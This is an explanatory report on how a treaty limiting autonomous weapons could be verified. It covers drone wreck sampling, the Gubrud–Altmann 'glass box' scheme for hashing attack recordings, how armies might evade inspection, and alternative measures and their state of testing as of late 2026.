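The number of drones lost in a long war would make it hard to hide widespread cheating. If one in 100 of an army's drones were autonomous, and investigators examined 300 readable wrecks chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one that was autonomous would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one wreck in ten were readable, they would need to collect 3,000. That is feasible in a war where, by Kallenborn's count, each side has built more than a million drones. But the wrecks would not really be a random sample, because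 an army could save its autonomous drones for a few important attacks or make them harder to recover. In peacetime there would be almost no wrecks to examine, so the method could not verify a limit on stocks.

It would also help least with drones that work in both modes. If a wreck contains a working radio and software for choosing targets, investigators can tell that the drone could have attacked on its own, but they need a trustworthy record of the pilot's commands to tell whether it did.

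## Checking human control after each attack

Only the army that flew a drone can keep a full record of the pilot's commands, and it may later have reasons to alter that record. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to expose alterations. Each army would record its attacks and keep the recordings, while a treaty body would collect only a short code computed from each one. If anyone later changed a recording, it would no longer match its code. Gubrud and Altmann wrote the proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of researchers who want limits on military robots. Altmann (2024) restated it with some additions in *Verification Is Possible*.

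Inspection before use fails because an army can change a drone's software after inspectors leave. Gubrud (2014) therefore suggested in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that inspectors check whether a person decided on each attack, instead of trying to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode.

### The duty and the record

The proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons and impose a duty that inspectors could check. Whenever a state used force through a robotic weapon, an accountable person would have to select the target and decide to attack it. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's own target recognition, or would have to hold fire. If several possible targets appeared on the screen, the operator might have to take one deliberate action to select a target and another to attack it. Gubrud and Altmann would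 exempt human-supervised defences against missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a person to react, provided the defences never attack people.

Suppose a large drone fires a missile at a military truck. The check would work roughly like this:

1. The operator and the commander unlock the control station with personal keys that identify them.
2. The station records what the operator sees and every command. A camera also films the operator's hands on the controls. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the truck until shortly after the command to fire.
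3. A tamper-proof device at the station computes a code from the recording and stores it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
4. A second glass box on the drone detects the launch and stores the time, along with a code computed from the drone's own data. The station also sends its code to this box.
5. Inspectors visit periodically to collect the codes and check that the boxes work. Altmann adds that an army could gather the codes on a national server for the treaty body to download.
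6. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the treaty body asks for some of them. It recomputes the codes and examines what the operator saw and did.

The command has to come before the launch to have caused it. If the drone's box contains the station's code, the two were in contact during the attack. The treaty body could choose attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann's examples of suspicious signs are a reaction that seems too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the army could have had operators for.

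This duty is stricter than anything in the Geneva drafts. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but let a weapon pick its own targets within set limits. Under such a rule, the station would have to record the limits on target type, area and time, and the drone would have to record whether it stayed within them.

### What the code proves

The code is a hash, a fixed-length string that a function can compute from any file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the string begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the whole string, which then begins ef537f25. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) put all 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through the same function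 and also got 64 characters.

The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct a file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash. If an army submits the hash of a recording in March and hands over the recording in November, inspectors can hash it themselves. A match shows that nobody has changed the recording since March, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

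If a thief stole the treaty body's database, the time stamps would show how often an army attacked and when. Gubrud and Altmann say that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes stored beside the time stamps. If the database also listed the control stations, an enemy could see which units were busy. Inspectors could reduce the risk by collecting the codes weeks late, but a dishonest army would then have longer to tamper with the boxes.

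### How many attacks to check

Inspectors would not need to watch every recording. If a share *f* of the recorded attacks broke the rule and inspectors checked *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of attacks broke the rule and inspectors checked 60 randomly chosen recordings, their chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. That chance would be almost the same whether the army had made 10,000 attacks or a million. If only 0.1% of attacks broke the rule, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 recordings for the same chance. If each recording took an hour, one analyst could check 60 in two weeks, but 3,000 would take well over a year.

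The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every violation in the sample. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching at least one in the sample of 60 would fall from 95% to 78%.

The sample also covers only the attacks that the army recorded. Suppose an army makes 10,000 attacks, 500 of them autonomous, and lodges hashes only for the other 9,500. Inspectors could check all 9,500 recordings and find nothing wrong, because each one is genuine and shows a person in control.

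To find the missing 500, inspectors would need an outside list of attacks, compiled from wreckage, hospital records, satellite images or witnesses' videos. They could then ask the army for its records of a random sample of these attacks. The same formula applies, with *f* now the share of attacks that the army failed to record. If it left out 5%, a sample of 60 would include at least one unrecorded attack about 95% of the time. But outsiders would probably miss many attacks on isolated positions, where an army could most safely hide autonomous attacks.

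Matching an attack to its record would be difficult in a large war. At 1,000 attacks a day, one happens about every 86 seconds, so a witness who could only place an attack within a ten-minute period would have about seven records to choose from. Gubrud mentions that the records might also include the place, which would help.

Under the 2013 proposal, states would also have to register all their remotely operated weapons. If investigators recovered an unregistered drone, or one that had never carried a glass box, they would have evidence of a violation even if they didn't know how the drone chose its target. The wreckage examiners Kallenborn describes would find such a violation easier to establish than autonomy.

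The records also cannot show an autonomous mode that an army has never used. An army could keep pilots in control through years of small conflicts and save the banned software for the first day of a major war. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge a significant risk of such secret preparations, but reply that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. Mittelsteadt quotes the former American defence official Paul Nitze, who said verification should detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". A check that takes months could meet that standard in a long war but probably not after a surprise attack.

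### Staged footage and hurried approval

An army could seal a false recording as easily as a true one. It might let the drone choose the target while an actor at a control station presses buttons that do nothing, or send generated video to the recorder. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. They rely on personal keys, glass boxes at both ends and inspectors who check the installation to make the evidence hard to forge. The two recordings would also have to agree. Footage prepared the day before would not show the truck that the drone hit, so a forger would have to invent a matching scene within moments.

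Video generators have improved greatly since 2013, but Altmann's 2024 article does not discuss them. He says only that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. Until somebody has tried hard to fool the boxes, there is little basis for judging how well they would resist cheating by a government with good engineers.

An operator can also approve whatever the computer suggests without judging it, and an authentic recording would still show a person pressing the button. The recording would at least show how long the person took. An operator who approved 30 targets in a minute spent two seconds on each, on average, which is hard to defend as a decision. But spending 20 seconds on a target does not prove that the operator thought about it.

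Gubrud and Altmann's best answer is the rule that commanders must not depend on the machine to recognise targets. Software could still draw a box around a likely tank, but the commander would need to see enough to recognise the tank without it. A reviewer watching the same picture months later could judge whether it was clear enough for that. If the picture showed only a grey smudge labelled "tank", the attack would have broken the rule, however long the operator looked at it. Under the much vaguer December 2025 text, states were to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions, "as much as possible".

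### Exploding drones, jamming and numbers

The scheme best suits a large drone that fires a missile and returns with its glass box. Most of the drones in Ukraine explode on their targets, which would destroy the box. Altmann answers that such a weapon would send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would compute both hashes. This saves the data, but the two hashes no longer provide independent evidence because the station produces both. He says someone still has to devise the rules for these weapons.

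This arrangement also needs a working radio link, which jamming often cuts. Suppose a pilot marks a tank, the link fails when the drone is 500 metres away from it, and software steers the drone for the rest of the flight. The station's recording would show the pilot choosing the tank, but nothing after the link failed. If the software lost the tank in smoke and picked another vehicle, the recording would look the same.

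Neither Altmann's article nor the 2013 paper deals with jamming. A treaty could require the pilot to stay in contact with the drone until impact, but armies would then have to give up the guidance that makes their drones useful under jamming. It could instead allow the recording to stop when the pilot marks the target, but that would leave the last few seconds unchecked. Drones that trail an optical fibre would avoid the problem because nobody can jam the cable, but they can fly only as far as it reaches.

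Storage would be manageable even for millions of attacks. If Ukraine had used all 4.5 million of the attack drones it planned to buy in 2025, and each attack had produced 150 megabytes of video, the total would have been 675 terabytes, which fits on 34 large hard drives. The hashes alone would fit on a cheap memory stick.

The boxes are harder to provide. Altmann says the extra cost would be negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons, and that armies already record their remote attacks routinely. Both points are reasonable for a drone worth millions of dollars, but a $50 box would add a tenth to the price of a $500 drone. An army could put boxes only in the pilots' equipment, but inspectors would then have to check thousands of sets of goggles and radios in cellars and trenches near the front. They could avoid going there by downloading the hashes from a national server,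 but that would not show that the boxes were genuine.

Control stations also get destroyed in war. An army with something to hide could blame a missing recording on enemy shelling, and sometimes the claim would be true. A rule that pilots upload each recording within a day would limit this excuse, but neither Altmann nor the 2013 paper covers records lost in combat.

### States and groups outside the treaty

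An armed group that builds drones in a garage will not deposit hashes with anyone, and neither will a state that refuses to join a ban. Altmann offers no technical answer to this. He argues that a ban would serve states' own "enlightened" interests and calls political will the main problem.

Limiting the risk to members has a legal precedent. Lamberth and Scharre note that before ratifying the 1925 protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if another country failed to comply. States could attach a similar condition to a duty of human control. That would reassure an army facing an enemy outside the treaty, but the duty could lapse in the wars where people most wanted it.

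A member might still keep records when its enemy did not, because it could use them to answer false accusations. It would give up some secrecy, but not necessarily a weapon.

### Other ways to check

Mittelsteadt examines measures that would not require a recording of each attack, as do Lamberth and Scharre. Mittelsteadt also raises the idea of showing inspectors only one part of a weapon's software, much as chemical companies show inspectors some rooms and cover the equipment in others.

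| Measure | What it would verify | What states would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous software monitoring | Nobody has changed the software since an inspection | Unannounced updates, and control over a foreign sensor on the weapon |
| An inspected checkpoint in the software | Only a person can order the weapon to fire | Secrecy about that part, some speed, and the cost of redesign |
| Functions fixed in hardware | A software update cannot add a banned function | Quick changes to that function |
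| Limits on visible features | The weapons that inspectors see are not in the banned class | All weapons of that class, including piloted ones |
| Rules on observable conduct | Machines behaved as agreed where others could watch | Some freedom of movement and surprise |

Mittelsteadt imagines a device for continuous monitoring that periodically hashes a weapon's software and broadcasts the result. An army would object that broadcasting makes a drone easier to find.

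He also suggests a sensor that picks up the faint radio waves electronics give off. It would learn the normal pattern and report any unfamiliar one, without reading the software. He cites American-funded research in which a similar method detected hostile software more than 99% of the time. But he warns that wear, power lines and radar jamming can alter the pattern, and jamming is common on battlefields. If each sensor gave a false alarm on only 1% of days, an army with 10,000 drones would average 100 false alarms a day.

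A software checkpoint would be less intrusive than opening all of a weapon's code to inspectors. Mittelsteadt divides a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which they may not examine and must assume contain AI. The checkpoint, a short program between the two, would control which commands could pass. For example, a secret navigation system could send coordinates to the missile launcher, but only a person could send the order to fire. Inspectors would then have to understand one simple program instead of millions of lines of code.

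This works on a drone that carries missiles, because aiming and firing are separate steps. A drone that explodes on its target attacks by steering into it, so a checkpoint that let software steer would also let the software attack. Designers could require a pilot's command to arm the explosive, but a pilot might arm it at take-off and leave the rest to the software.

Engineers could put the checkpoint in memory that nobody can rewrite and leave everything else open to change. This would remove much of the objection to fixed hardware, because an army could still update its navigation and its defences against jamming. Mittelsteadt expects armies to make such changes gradually, as they design new weapons, so the changes would do little about drones already in service.

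Limits on visible features are the easiest to verify. Gubrud and Altmann thought inspectors could readily check a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles, since most have no room for a person. For aircraft, Altmann would have inspectors look for bomb bays, attachment points under the wings and machine guns. He considers a ban the best solution for verification but accepts that it is too late for one, because too many countries own armed drones. Lamberth and Scharre's less drastic version would limit size, weight, endurance or payload. It could work for large aircraft, but a payload limit low enough to affect small attack drones would also cover camera drones that can carry a grenade.

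Rules on conduct can be checked without knowing what is inside the machine. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous warships behave near other ships, including how they signal before using force. Other crews could check compliance with radar and cameras, much as monitors in eastern Ukraine watched for banned drone flights in 2020. But a navy could change its ships' behaviour with a software update, so past compliance would not guarantee that the ships would keep following the rules.

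Such rules have also broken down in wartime. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give a warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany at first tried to comply, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink a submarine on the surface. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany initially avoided bombing each other's cities. That restraint collapsed after German bombers strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940. Rules on conduct therefore look more useful for preventing accidents in peacetime than for limiting autonomous weapons in war.

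### Trials and government support

As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone building the glass-box scheme into a weapon or testing it on one, and no government has publicly endorsed it. Gubrud presented it to the UN's advisory board on disarmament in 2014. Ten years later, Altmann was still calling for development and simulations, followed by hardware tests with governments. Mittelsteadt likewise describes his hashing device and radio sensor as theoretical.

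The closest engineering work is on data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes FlexHEG, a proposed design with an extra processor in a tamper-proof case that would produce verifiable records of how an operator trained a model. FlexHEG's designers recommend publishing the circuit designs so that outsiders can check them, which is also the idea behind the glass box. However, a data centre has steady power and a fixed location, and it is not under attack.

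The requirement for traceability was the closest the Geneva talks came to a duty to keep records. The ICRC had urged states to retain this requirement as part of implementing the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Mexico's delegate welcomed it on 2 September 2026, according to a machine-generated transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Two days later, the expert group adopted its report without the requirement. The group could return to traceability when it drafts an instrument, although Russia still wants each state to choose its own form of human control.

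States could try the scheme before there is a treaty. Altmann suggests that they could voluntarily give hashes of their recordings to an intermediary they trust, who would later confirm that a recording was authentic. As a model for tests, he points to the UK-Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. Two friendly armies could run a similar exercise with drones on a training range and ask a third army to try to cheat.
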